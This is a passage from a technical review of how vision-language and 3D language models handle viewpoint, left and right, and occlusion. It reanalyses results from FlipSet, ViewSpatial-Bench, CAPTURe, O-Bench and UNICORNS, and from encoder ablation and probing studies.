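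Some of the low accuracy was there before the observer was turned, since the 750 questions come from the filtered set, on which LEO scored only 19.1%. The new descriptions may also be worded differently from those the models trained on. Rewriting each description without turning the observer would show how much the wording lowers accuracy.

Every model scored lower on questions about the nearest or farthest object (4% to 16%) than on questions about direction (15% to 25%), so the results don't show that direction is the hardest part. But if the direction questions have four possible answers, guessing would give 25%, and no model clearly beats that.

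Ma and colleagues also note that 3D-LLM did best on questions about whether an object is present, with 44.2%, and credit its point-by-point encoding. But all five scores on these questions are multiples of 1/52, which suggests there were only 13 questions, each asked at four headings. If so, 3D-LLM gave only two more correct answers than Chat-Scene out of 52.

The wrong answers would be more informative than any of these scores. If the observer turns to face the window and LEO's answer is still "door", the model is still using the old heading, whereas "desk" would mean a different error. Some tests for image-based models do record this distinction by including the answer from the camera's viewpoint among the options.

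### What a monkey sees on a card

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FlipSet, a test with 28 cards, each shown with its answer options in 12 different orders. One picture shows an upright card with "81" printed on it and a plush monkey sitting behind it. The model has to choose what the monkey sees on the card: "18", the expected answer; "81", the camera's view; "78", which resembles the expected answer; or "87", an unrelated choice.

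Wang and colleagues tested 103 publicly available models with between 1 and 90 billion parameters. The models gave the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers and the expected answer in 8.96%. Random guessing would give the expected answer 25% of the time, and 91% of the models did worse. The paper's abstract describes the three-quarters figure as a share of errors, but it is a share of all answers. The camera's view made up about 83% of errors.

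The answer key is flawed because it assumes that the monkey sees the text rotated by 180 degrees, as someone across a table would see a card lying flat. From behind an upright card, the monkey would see blank paper or, if the ink showed through, a mirror image. "81" becomes "18" whether it is rotated or mirrored, but "q" becomes "b" when rotated and "p" when mirrored. DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat reasoned that a "q" looks like a "p" from the opposite side, and the key counts this as an error.

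The accuracy figures are therefore unreliable. The bias towards the camera's view is better established, since the monkey wouldn't see a normal "q" under either interpretation. Still, some models may have answered "q" because they treated the question as being about what is printed on the card.

Wang and colleagues then gave 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. When asked only whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, the models were right 90.4% of the time. When asked for the text rotated by 180 degrees, without reference to the monkey's viewpoint, they were right 26.1% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The same 24 models averaged 10.3% on the main task. Models that were better at rotation also tended to do better on the main task (a correlation of 0.75), but accuracy at recognising that the views differ was almost uncorrelated with main-task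 accuracy (0.01).

Wang and colleagues conclude that models have both abilities but can't combine them. They expect accuracy on the main task to equal the product of the two control scores, and 22 of the 24 models score lower. But an average rotation score of 26.1% is barely better than guessing, so most of these models had little ability to rotate text.

Guessing can also explain the shortfall of the stronger models, without requiring a separate failure to combine two abilities. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 50.5% on rotation, the expected score for a model that can rotate 34% of the cards and guesses on the rest (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.505). If it gives the camera's view on the main task whenever it can't rotate the card, it should score 34% there, and it scored 33.9%. For InternVL2.5-38B, the same calculation gives 35%, and the model scored 31%.

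### Left and right from someone else's position

*Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can switch between viewpoints when told which one to use. Its computer-generated pictures show a person near a car, sofa or similar object, with a basketball placed at 10-degree steps around the object. The model answers questions such as "From the woman's viewpoint, is the ball to the left of the car?" Other versions of the question specify the camera's or the car's viewpoint, or none.

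When the question did not specify a viewpoint, six of the nine models used the camera's, and the other three showed no clear preference. GPT-4o was right 78.3% of the time when told to use the camera's viewpoint, but it averaged about 51% on the other two viewpoints, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

GPT-4o could score near 50% without guessing, because a model that always answered from the camera's viewpoint, whatever the instruction, would be correct half the time. The person always faces right in the picture, and the car faces left or right, so their frames of reference are a quarter turn from the camera's. Half of the ball's positions count as left for the camera, but only half of those also count as left for the person. The positions on the camera's right divide in the same way.

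With a half turn, the two explanations make different predictions, because the camera's answer is then always wrong. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case. A simulated robot receives instructions such as "find the plant right of the sofa", and a trial counts as a success only if the robot reaches the plant on the sofa's own right. With each arrangement, Qwen2.5-VL had ten attempts:

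| Arrangement | Successes, viewpoint not stated | Successes, "from your perspective" |
|---|---|---|
| sofa facing the robot | 0 | 9 |
| wheelchair facing away from the robot | 10 | 8 |

The sofa's right is the robot's left, while the wheelchair's right is also the robot's right. Qwen2.5-VL used the camera's frame in both cases. The instruction didn't rule that out, so the ten failures with the sofa show a preference for that frame rather than an inability to take another viewpoint. But when Chen and colleagues added definitions of the two frames and worked examples to the prompt, the model succeeded only once in ten attempts.

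Results on real pictures are harder to interpret. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven image-based models on five tasks. The table shows their average score on each task, in percent.

| Task | Viewpoint | Average | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| where one object is relative to another | camera | 39 | 25 |
| which way a person is looking | camera | 26 | 26 |
| where something is relative to a person | that person | 37 | 31 |
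| which way a person is looking | that person | 43 | 25 |
| where an object is, for someone standing at a second object and facing a third | imagined observer | 26 | 26 |

The paper's abstract says the models do better from the camera's viewpoint than from a person's, but in its results they score 33.2% from the camera's and 35.7% from a person's. The fourth task probably causes much of this reversal. In it, the models judge where a person is looking relative to that person's own body, and since people mostly look roughly ahead, "front" is likely to be a good guess. On the tasks about where something is, the models beat guessing by about 14 points from the camera's viewpoint and by 5 or 6 from a person's. Those two tasks use different sets of photographs, so the comparison is only rough.

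The last task is most like the rotation test. In one example, the observer stands at a bookshelf facing a window. A sofa is 2 metres to the right and 1 metre ahead, so the answer is "front-right". On average, the models did no better than guessing.

### Matching people and objects between pictures

A model that receives separate pictures instead of one merged scan has to work out that the lamp in one picture is the same lamp as in another. *Seeing from Another Perspective* (Yeh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with All-Angles Bench, which has 2,132 three-option questions about 90 scenes, each filmed from at least three positions.

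In the 2026 version of the paper, people answered 82.0% of a sample of 250 questions correctly, and the best of five models answered 59.6% correctly. The gap was widest in putting the cameras in clockwise order, where people got 88.9% right and the models got between 11% and 33%, no better than guessing. That part of the sample apparently has only 18 questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was also close to guessing on the full benchmark, at 34.1%. SpaceR, a model trained for spatial reasoning, reached 51.1%.

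Most questions also have a partner that swaps the pictures or changes the wording. For instance, one question points out a man in the first picture and asks the model to find him in the second, and its partner does the reverse. On questions about direction, each of six leading models got only one version right in more than 40% of pairs. If a model's answers to the two versions were unrelated, this would happen in 50% of pairs at 50% accuracy, and in 48% at 40% accuracy. As in the rotation test, success on one version is a poor predictor of success on the other.

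On questions about distance, GPT-4o answered exactly one of the two questions correctly in about 70% of pairs. If its two answers were independent and it was equally accurate on both versions, we would expect this in at most 50% of pairs. GPT-4o may have kept choosing the same picture as the one taken from closer, even when the partner question reversed the correct answer.

Counting people across several pictures tests whether a model can match the same person between them, without involving left and right. Yeh and colleagues took 55 scenes in which one picture showed everyone, then cropped the footage so that no single picture did. GPT-4o sometimes reported the largest number of people in any one picture. It did better on the cropped scenes when the prompt told it to describe each person and compare the descriptions before counting. InternVL2.5-38B was already good at counting across pictures,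 and the same prompt helped it little or made it worse.

Poor matching is therefore a separate problem for image-based models. It can't explain why LEO and the other models with 3D input fail the rotation test, because their scans already combine the views.

### Captions, the picture's own left and right, and mental rotation

Researchers have suggested three explanations for the bias towards the camera's view. The first is that training captions rarely state a frame of reference. *Allocentric Perceiver* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph that could be captioned either "the bag is to the left of the man" or "the bag is to the right of the man", depending on whether the direction is judged from the camera's viewpoint or the man's. Lee and colleagues add that people naturally describe a picture on a screen from the viewer's side.

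Lee and colleagues' tests in other languages support this explanation. English speakers describe the nearer of two balls as "in front", while Hausa speakers usually prefer to describe the farther one that way. GPT-4o followed the English convention in Hausa too. The geometry is the same in both languages, so GPT-4o's preference probably comes from training text that is mostly English or translated from it. This explains which frame a model uses by default, but not why it fails when the question specifies another frame.

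Fine-tuning results offer some further support. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on about 43,000 examples from all five of their tasks, and its overall score rose from 35.9% to 82.1%. But the training examples came largely from the same automatic procedure as the test, and the model's score on VSI-Bench's direction questions rose only from 46.0% to 46.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning the patterns of ViewSpatial-Bench. Training a blind model on the same examples would test this, but other groups can't easily do so because, according to *GeoAnchor* (2026), Li and colleagues have not released the training set.

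The second explanation is that left and right in the picture interfere with working out left and right from another viewpoint. In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang and colleagues withheld the pictures from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ViewSpatial-Bench. Its score fell by 14.8 points on questions from the camera's viewpoint and rose by 1.1 points on questions from other viewpoints. They take the rise as a sign of interference, but with roughly 3,000 questions from other viewpoints, a change that small could easily be chance. The result does show that the pictures weren't helping the model answer those questions.

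Their scores on 3DSRBench, another set of questions about pictures, are stronger evidence. These two question types both depend on which way an object faces, and guessing gives 50% on each:

| Model | What is in front of an object | What is to its left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 81.3 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.5 | 35.2 |

The models fall below 50% only on "left", where the left side of the picture is the wrong answer whenever the object faces the camera. If they simply couldn't tell which way objects face, they should do badly on both. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

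The third explanation is that models are poor at mental rotation, which fits their near-chance score on rotated text in FlipSet. Wang and colleagues' system gives some idea of how much rotation and interference each contribute, because it calculates the object's frame outside the model and then gives the model the question without the picture. Putting the picture back lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on "left" from 52.6% to 45.7%, but the 32-billion-parameter version's score only fell from 61.6% to 61.0%. The picture seems to interfere with the smaller model's answers even after the rotation has been done for it. The larger model's difficulty probably lies mostly in working out the other frame.

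These explanations don't apply equally to models with 3D input. A point cloud has no left or right edge, so LEO can't be copying directions from a picture. The training data for these models does lack stated viewpoints. Weak rotation could matter too, but only once a model uses the description of the observer, and LEO's score hardly depends on that description. Its failure may therefore come from training that seldom required it to use the observer's heading. The failure is probably not inherent to 3D language models, since Nanri and colleagues' fine-tuned 3D-LLaVA learned to use a pose.

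## Testing objects that are hidden or were never scanned

The lamp can end up on an observer's other side when the observer turns, and it can disappear behind the wardrobe when the observer walks. A model then has to infer what is behind the wardrobe or answer that there isn't enough information. To test this, researchers need to know what each observer can see.

### What the wardrobe hides from A

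A depth buffer gives the answer for any observer, as it did for PoseRecover's cameras. A point r metres to the observer's right and d metres ahead appears in the picture at column r/d, where 0 is the middle. If the lamps are 30 centimetres wide, A's view contains the following:

| Object | Metres to A's right | Metres ahead | Columns in A's picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp at (3,2) | 0.85 to 1.15 | 2 | 0.425 to 0.575 |
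| lamp at (1,2) | −1.15 to −0.85 | 2 | −0.575 to −0.425 |
| wardrobe | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The wardrobe is nearer the camera than the lamp at (3,2) and covers every column the lamp would fill. If the wardrobe is also tall enough, the depth buffer keeps only the wardrobe in those columns, and the lamp's visible share is zero. Nothing stands in front of the other lamp.

If A steps 0.6 metres to the right without turning, the wardrobe spans columns −0.4 to 0.2 and the lamp spans columns 0.125 to 0.275, so half of the lamp comes into view. After 0.75 metres, A can see the lamp's whole width. A series of steps like this would complement the rotation test, since it changes what A can see but not which lamp is to the right of the bed.

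The visible share is harder to calculate for real scans because there are gaps between the scanned points. If the pixels are very small, some of the lamp's points show through gaps in the wardrobe. An object scanned from all sides also hides its own back, so its visible share stays below 100% even when nothing else is in the way. For both reasons, any cut-off for counting an object as visible is partly a matter of choice.

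The full scan still contains the lamp, but an image-based model with only A's picture has to guess that it exists. Its only clue is that bedside lamps often come in pairs.

### Counting what a black box covers

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether image-based models can use that kind of clue. A black box covers part of a regular pattern, such as a grid of cups, and the model has to give the total number of objects, assuming the pattern continues behind the box. The test has 924 photographs and 1,250 generated pictures. The photographs contain an average of 61 objects, with 14 hidden, and the generated pictures contain 5 to 15 dots or squares, with about 3 hidden.

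For a true count y and an answer a, the error is |y − a| / (y + a). GPT-4o answered 23 for a photograph of 19 bottle caps, which gives an error of 4/42, or 9.5%. This is roughly half the ordinary percentage error. A response without a number counts as 100%. The table shows average errors in percent.

| | Photographs, no box | Photographs, with box | Generated, no box | Generated, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
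| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
| Molmo-7B | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| people, on 100 pictures of each kind | – | 3.8 | – | 0.9 |

On the photographs, the models make most of their errors even without the box, so CAPTURe largely measures counting. Based on the average numbers of objects, a program that counted the visible objects perfectly and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of about 13% on the photographs and 16% on the generated pictures. All four models did worse than this program on the photographs. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL did better than it on the generated pictures, so they probably continue the pattern to some extent.

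Pothiraj and colleagues separated counting from occlusion by giving GPT-4o the objects' coordinates as text. Its error on the covered photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it was given the coordinates of the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it was also given those of the hidden objects. Failures to find the visible objects and to infer the hidden ones therefore each account for about 6 percentage points of GPT-4o's error.

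In the generated pictures, errors grew with the number of hidden dots but much less with the total number. The models could still name the shape of the pattern in 69% of the covered pictures, compared with 33% for guessing, so they often recognised a pattern that they couldn't complete. They also tended to answer with familiar numbers, which were 8, 9, 10 or 12 for GPT-4o and 5 or 10 for InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL.

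GPT-4o's lead on the photographs may be slightly inflated, because Pothiraj and colleagues used GPT-4o to select them and kept only those in which it detected a pattern with very high confidence.

### Recognising partly hidden objects

When a wardrobe stands in front of a bed, the viewer has no grid to continue and must infer the hidden part from knowing what beds look like. O-Bench tests something closer to this. Liu, Gao and colleagues (*Beyond the Visible*, 2025) built it by taking photographs of fully visible objects and pasting a plausible generated object in front of or beside each one, so they know exactly what is hidden. The benchmark has 1,365 pictures and 4,588 questions. Three volunteers each answered 500 questions to provide a human comparison.

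The table gives accuracy in percent for the best of the 22 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the best open one, Molmo-72B.

| Task | Guessing | Molmo-72B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| does one named object partly hide another? | 50 | 63.2 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| is this object partly hidden? | 50 | 68.6 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
| which description fits the whole object? | 25 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
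| reasoning from the whole object, such as how many tyres a truck has | 25 | 45.1 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| how much of the object is hidden? | 25 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| average | 35 | 51.6 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

Liu and colleagues found that most models recognized fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as hidden when the question didn't name the object in front. When open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, 61% of their errors were underestimates. The images imitate natural photographs, in which most occlusions are slight, so the models may have missed some hidden objects because they overlooked a small overlap rather than because they misunderstood occlusion.

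Models also get worse at identifying an object's shape as more of it is hidden. On average, they chose the right description 57.3% of the time when less than a fifth of the object was hidden, and 36.8% of the time when at least two fifths was hidden.

Finally, the models struggle with quantities. In the question about how much of an object is hidden, they choose among four ranges, each 5 percentage points wide. The hidden share is one minus the visible share from A's example. The 22 models averaged 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so they can't reliably estimate from a picture what a depth buffer would compute. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their overall scores by about 5 points, a small gain compared with the 27-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people.

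### Newer models often answer anyway

The four models tested in CAPTURe date from 2024, and the newest in O-Bench dates from 2025. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) reuses CAPTURe's photographs, but it tests a specialised counting network. Two other benchmarks give some idea of how models from 2026 handle missing evidence.

*VB* (Tripathi, 2026) uses 100 scenes, each photographed twice with one physical change in between, such as moving an object that blocked the view. In the main test, a detail that the first photograph doesn't show is visible in the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about the first photograph in 85 scenes. In those scenes, it was also right about the second photograph 66% of the time, compared with 87% when the photograph stayed the same and the question was reversed. It was therefore better at recognising that a detail was out of view than that it had come into view.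 The instruction not to guess may have made it more cautious. Only 20 of the scenes concern occlusion, and *VB* doesn't report a separate score for them.

*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tests models on pairs of simulated physics videos. In the occlusion pairs, the videos are identical except that an opaque wall hides the outcome in one of them, so the model should answer the question when the outcome is visible and decline when it is hidden. With an ordinary prompt, a version of Gemini 3.1 Pro limited to brief reasoning declined in 21.9% of the hidden cases. When told to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, it declined in 88.9%.

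The extra refusals were mostly appropriate. Over the whole benchmark, which also includes chaotic motion and flawed questions, this version declined only 4.9% of answerable questions with the new prompt, up from 1.6%. It can often recognise missing evidence, but by default it answers anyway. A low score on a test that doesn't invite models to decline may therefore reflect their tendency to answer as much as their perception.

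### UNICORNS and questions that a scan can't settle

UNICORNS, from October 2026, tests 3D language models on such questions. Zhao and colleagues wrote 11,387 questions about 557 ScanNet scans and reserved 3,136 for testing. Half of the test questions are ordinary controls with a definite answer. The other half are challenges, each derived from a control, with 196 in each of eight categories.

Two categories contain questions about things the scan doesn't show, either beyond the scanned area or inside a closed container. Two more are ambiguous, one because it names only a class of object that occurs more than once, and the other because it adds a word such as "large" that still fits several objects. The remaining four contradict the scene by referring to an absent object, giving an object the wrong colour, misstating whether one object is above or below another, or assuming an object will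 fit where it is too big.

A response passes only if it is the right kind of response and the scene supports every claim in it. When asked what was in the building next door, one model correctly replied that it could see only the scanned room. It failed because it then added that there was no building next door, which the scene did not support. Three language models judge each response by majority vote, and in an audit of 480 responses their verdicts agreed with human judgments 95% of the time.

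Zhao and colleagues tested six released models without training them on UNICORNS. The table gives the percentage of responses that passed in the unobserved and ambiguous categories, in all eight challenge categories combined, and in the controls. SceneCOT, a 2026 model new to this comparison, reasons step by step about specific objects in the scan.

| Model | Beyond the scan | Closed container | Several of one class | Modifier fits several | All eight | Controls |
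|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | 2.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.2 | 32.3 |
| 3D-LLM | 4.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 47.1 |
| Chat-3D v2 | 0.5 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 13.7 | 53.3 |
| Chat-Scene | 2.6 | 17.9 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 17.5 | 51.5 |
| SceneCOT | 19.4 | 35.2 | 7.1 | 20.4 | 39.1 | 30.8 |
| GPT4Scene | 15.3 | 42.4 | 8.7 | 7.7 | 40.94 | 61.22 |

GPT4Scene, which works from images, has the best challenge score, 40.94%, about 20 points below its score on the controls. The challenge score overstates how well the model handles missing evidence, because it combines an average of 63% on the four kinds of contradiction with an average of only 18% on the four categories in the table.

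The models fail mostly because they give the wrong kind of response. SceneCOT gave the required kind for 39.2% of the challenges and passed 39.1%, so false details almost never caused an otherwise suitable response to fail. It answered 51% of the challenges directly. It may have learned to do this in training, since standard datasets such as ScanQA reward short, definite answers. In the test, each model received only its usual input, with no suggestion that it could decline or ask for clarification.

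Some of the rules are also debatable. When asked what is in a closed kitchen cabinet, a person might reasonably reply that they can't see inside but would expect dishes. The judges must fail that reply because the rules make no exception for guesses. In the "large" questions, one candidate can have almost twice the volume of another, or about a quarter more length in each dimension if the shapes match. Many people would then take "the large one" to mean the bigger one.

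UNICORNS has no human scores, but a related test does. In *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed image-based models frames from recorded walks through buildings, then asked 1,636 questions the models should decline and 1,636 answerable ones. The table shows the percentage declined, both overall and in the categories that resemble those in UNICORNS.

| Reason to decline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
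|---|---|---|
| the recording lacks the information | 86.3 | 99.1 |
| the robot would have to open or move something | 60.9 | 98.7 |
| the question assumes something false | 39.7 | 94.2 |
| several objects fit the reference | 4.4 | 88.6 |
| all categories, including matters of taste | 42.8 | 91.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of the six models, but it handled ambiguous references almost as badly as LEO did, so this failure isn't confined to small models or to models with 3D input. Recognising that information is missing seems easier for a larger model, but part of that success may come from the wording of the questions. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with 86.5% accuracy both with the pictures and without them. A model can tell from the wording alone that a question such as "Who put the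 vase on the table?" is unanswerable.

The same may apply to the questions in UNICORNS about what lies beyond the scan. These are about places such as the next building or the far side of a door, so a model can recognise them as unanswerable without looking at the scan. They don't cover an unscanned corner inside the room. If the camera never captured the lamp at (3,2), a question about that lamp still sounds ordinary, and a model has to check the scan to find that the answer is missing.

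### Denying the unicorn and naming its colour

GPT4Scene and Chat-Scene answered "no" to "Is there a unicorn on the table?" and then "white" to "What colour is the unicorn on the table?" "No" is a common answer to the first kind of question. But in ordinary training data, a question about an object's colour comes with an object that has one, so a model learns to supply a colour and seldom needs to check that the object exists. White is a likely guess because most unicorns in pictures and stories are white.

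The model can give contradictory answers without holding two beliefs about the room, because it produces each answer separately and nothing forces the second to agree with the first. The denial may not have depended on the room, since a model that couldn't see the room would probably also say that a bedroom has a table and no unicorn. A better test would ask about an object that is common in bedrooms but missing from this one.

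UNICORNS uses such objects in its absent-object category, where LEO passes 82.7% of the time. But LEO passes only 4.1% of the questions that assume a wrong colour and none of those that assume a false relation. A model that readily says "no" would produce this pattern if many absent-object questions ask whether something is visible, as a published example about a bag does. Ruling this out would require knowing how often LEO also says "no" when asked about objects that are present.

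### Cutting the scan down to one view

Zhao and colleagues also repeated the test with only the part of each scan that a virtual observer could see. They removed everything outside the observer's field of view, then used a depth buffer to remove hidden points. This left 42% to 56% of the points, depending on the category. They then reassessed what counted as a good response, because the smaller scan can change it. In the bedroom, "What colour is the lamp?" is ambiguous for a model with the full scan, but with only the points visible to A, the question has a clear answer because there is only one lamp.

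They ran this version only on SceneCOT and models fine-tuned from it, including one trained with their own method, HORN. Scores are percentages.

| | Challenges, full scan | Challenges, one view | Controls, full scan | Controls, one view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SceneCOT as released | 39.1 | 44.6 | 30.8 | 19.6 |
| SceneCOT fine-tuned on UNICORNS | 68.6 | 50.6 | 79.2 | 54.3 |

The released SceneCOT model did better on the challenges when it was given less of the room, but this doesn't necessarily mean that it handled occlusion well. Some questions that had called for clarification may now have had a single answer, and SceneCOT most often answers directly. Some controls may also have lost their target, so the model should now decline them. Zhao and colleagues kept the original grouping, so the scores don't show how many questions changed type. Separate results for the questions whose correct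 response stayed the same would show how much the missing points themselves affected performance.

### When half the object is missing

An incomplete scan can cause errors before the language model is involved. If the camera missed a chair's backrest, the scanned points have the shape of a stool, and the segmentation network may label the chair as a stool or merge it with the table beside it. LEO then samples the same number of points from every object, so the point count is the same whether or not the backrest was scanned.

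Missing surfaces can also reverse left and right. Suppose a sofa runs from x = 0 to x = 2, in metres, and a small table stands in front of it at x = 0.8. For an observer facing up the page, the table is 0.2 metres to the left of the sofa's centre. If the scan contains only the left half of the sofa, the apparent centre moves from x = 1 to x = 0.5, and the table is now 0.3 metres to its right. A model that applies the formula for s perfectly will then output "right". This would look like confusion about direction, but the incomplete scan caused the error.

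Standard benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such cases. ScanRefer left out the worst-scanned objects, and ScanNet's reference boxes enclose only the scanned points. If only half of a sofa was scanned, its reference box covers only that half, and a model gets full marks for predicting the same box.

The fine-tuned SceneCOT's 25-point drop on the controls is some evidence of how much missing scan points hurt performance, but the drop combines the effects of poorer recognition and questions that changed type. A cleaner experiment would remove part of one object at a time and run the segmentation network alone to see when the label changes. Giving the language model the correct label and full box for the same partial object would then show whether it still makes errors.

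### Occlusion and viewpoint in the same test

Most viewpoint tests avoid occlusion. Nanri and colleagues leave out objects hidden from the chosen pose. Real-3DQA's rotation test takes its answers from a list of directions and distances that doesn't record what blocks the view. Surprise3D allows hidden targets but groups its scores by question type. UNICORNS includes occlusion, but its false relations are only "above" and "below", which are the same for every observer.

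In *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (November 2026), Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues tested models on stacks of blocks instead of rooms, photographing each arrangement from the front and the side. In the set that tests depth, one picture can't show whether a block rests on the block seen below it or on another hidden behind that one. The model has to combine the two views and plan the moves that turn one arrangement into another.

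The table shows the percentage of the depth set's 110 problems solved in two setups. In the first, the models did the whole task. In the second, the same models only described the stacks in each view, then a solver merged the two descriptions and a standard planner chose the moves.

| Model | Whole task | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1 | 97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 95 |

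The models' descriptions of the two views disagreed on 31% of the block positions, and one of the two was always right. When the open models had to merge the views, they chose the right description 50% to 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly more than 91% of the time. Even that rate is too low when every block has to be right, because a model would solve a problem with four disputed positions only about 72% of the time (0.92 to the fourth power). In this set, the models could describe what each view showed but failed when combining the views.

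A scan has already merged its views, so this result doesn't carry over to 3D language models. The bedroom suggests a test that would suit them. It uses both observers and takes the wardrobe away by deleting its points:

| Question | Wardrobe present | Wardrobe deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A: "the lamp to the right of the bed" | (3,2) | (3,2) |
| B: "the lamp to the right of the bed" | (1,2) | (1,2) |
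| A: "How many lamps can I see?" | 1 | 2 |
| B: "How many lamps can I see?" | 2 | 2 |

A model that ignores the observer would choose the same lamp for A and B. A model that ignores occlusion would count two lamps every time. A model that considers only visible objects would choose the wrong lamp for A, but only while the wardrobe is there.

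## Finding where in the model the information is lost

Suppose A asks for the lamp to the right of the bed, and a 3D language model marks the lamp at (1,2) whether or not the wardrobe is there. The wardrobe isn't the cause, but the error could still arise at any of four places in the model:

| Place of loss | What goes wrong in the bedroom | Experiment that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| the encoder | its features don't record where the lamps are | train a probe to read the positions from the encoder's output |
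| the link to the language model | the features record the positions, but the tokens made from them don't | run the same probe before and after the link |
| the language model ignores the tokens | the tokens contain the positions, but the answer doesn't depend on them | blank or swap the tokens and see whether the answer changes |
| the language model can't do the geometry | it uses the positions but works out "right" incorrectly | give it the positions and A's heading as text |

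A probe is a small model trained to read one fact, such as which of two objects is closer, from the internal features of a larger model whose weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the fact is in the features. The larger model may still not use it, so the third experiment changes the features and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers have rarely run all four experiments on the same model, so any conclusion has to combine evidence from several models.

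### How much 3D structure encoders record

Image encoders record a good deal of geometry. *Parsing Visual Latents for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier probes that recovered depth, the direction surfaces face, and matching points in different pictures of the same thing. These probes don't show whether a language model can use any of this information.

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues set a harder test. Their probe had to use the features of four video frames to predict each pixel's depth, the camera's pose in each frame, and the positions of all visible points in one shared coordinate system. The table gives results for videos of large, cluttered scenes. Lower errors are better, and the pose score runs from 0 to 1.

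| Encoder | Input | Error in shared positions | Error in depth | Pose score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | one image at a time | 2.81 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| V-JEPA | video | 1.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| WAN2.1-14B, a video generator | video | 1.05 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Fast3R, trained on 3D data | several images together | 1.38 | 0.51 | 0.64 |

DINOv2 does about as well as Fast3R on depth, but its error is twice as large for positions in a coordinate system shared across frames. It processes each frame separately, so it records how far away things are in each frame without placing them in one room. The probe had to combine the frames itself. A language model that receives its pictures from an image encoder has to do the same, and the tests with stacks of blocks showed that open models merge two views badly.

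A point cloud already has shared positions, so the question for 3D models is what the encoder adds. *Pts3D-LLM* added features from a point-cloud encoder called Sonata to the Video-3D LLM design. With the released Video-3D LLM again set at 100, the score for locating objects rose from 100.4 to 102.8. The question-answering score rose from 100.1 to 100.3, which is less than the usual difference between training runs. The encoder's features therefore help the model locate objects but make little difference to its scores on the question-answering benchmarks. Both versions had the positions, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the positions themselves help.

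### Removing the encoder's features

In *Does Your 3D Encoder Really Work?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues sort 3D language models into the same three designs as before: object tokens (LEO), images (LLaVA-3D) and whole-scene tokens (LL3DA and 3D-LLM). Whole-scene models are closest in design to ordinary image-based models, but they score lower than the other two kinds. To find out why, Li and colleagues tested LL3DA on ScanQA with a newer language model, Qwen2-1.5B.

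LL3DA connects its encoder to the language model through a module called a Q-Former. The Q-Former starts from 32 learned vectors that are the same for every room, updates them with the encoder's features, and passes them to the language model. Li and colleagues tested the model intact, without the encoder's pretrained weights, and with all the encoder's features set to zero. CIDEr stayed between 76.6 and 77.4 in all three cases but fell to 1.1 in a fourth version, apparently the one without the Q-Former's output. The language model therefore needed the 32 vectors but not the room information they were supposed to carry. The vectors may have worked mainly as a fixed instruction about what kind of answer to give.

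The encoder mattered more under a second training scheme, borrowed from image-based models, where leaving out its pretrained weights lowered CIDEr from 77.2 to 71.2. Increasing the training data from 145,000 to 661,000 examples left CIDEr at about 77.

The language model may be unable to interpret the encoder's features because they are too unlike text. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the 3D tokens with written scene descriptions, converted into vectors by CLIP, an encoder that matches text with images. The model's CIDEr score was 75.7 with the descriptions and 76.3 with the 3D tokens, and they concluded that it can interpret 3D tokens well enough. But a model that ignored both inputs would also score about the same with either, so this experiment can't rule out the explanation.

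Li and colleagues also turned ScanQA into a multiple-choice test. The model scored 89.8% with the scene and 89.6% without it. When they removed a wrong option, which should make a question easier, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 76.6%. The model had apparently learned to infer the answer from the full set of options, perhaps because the wrong ones had been chosen to resemble the right one.

The proposed remedy, 3D-RDQA, trains the model to use the scene. Each training question appears twice in the same batch, once with tokens from the right room and once with tokens from a different room. When the room is wrong, the correct answer is a new option, E. A model that ignores the scene can't tell the two versions apart, and E is the most common answer in training.

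| Model trained on 3D-RDQA | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| no 3D input | 0% |
| 3D input | 59.0% |
| 3D input, with an extra pretraining stage on the same data | 76.3% |

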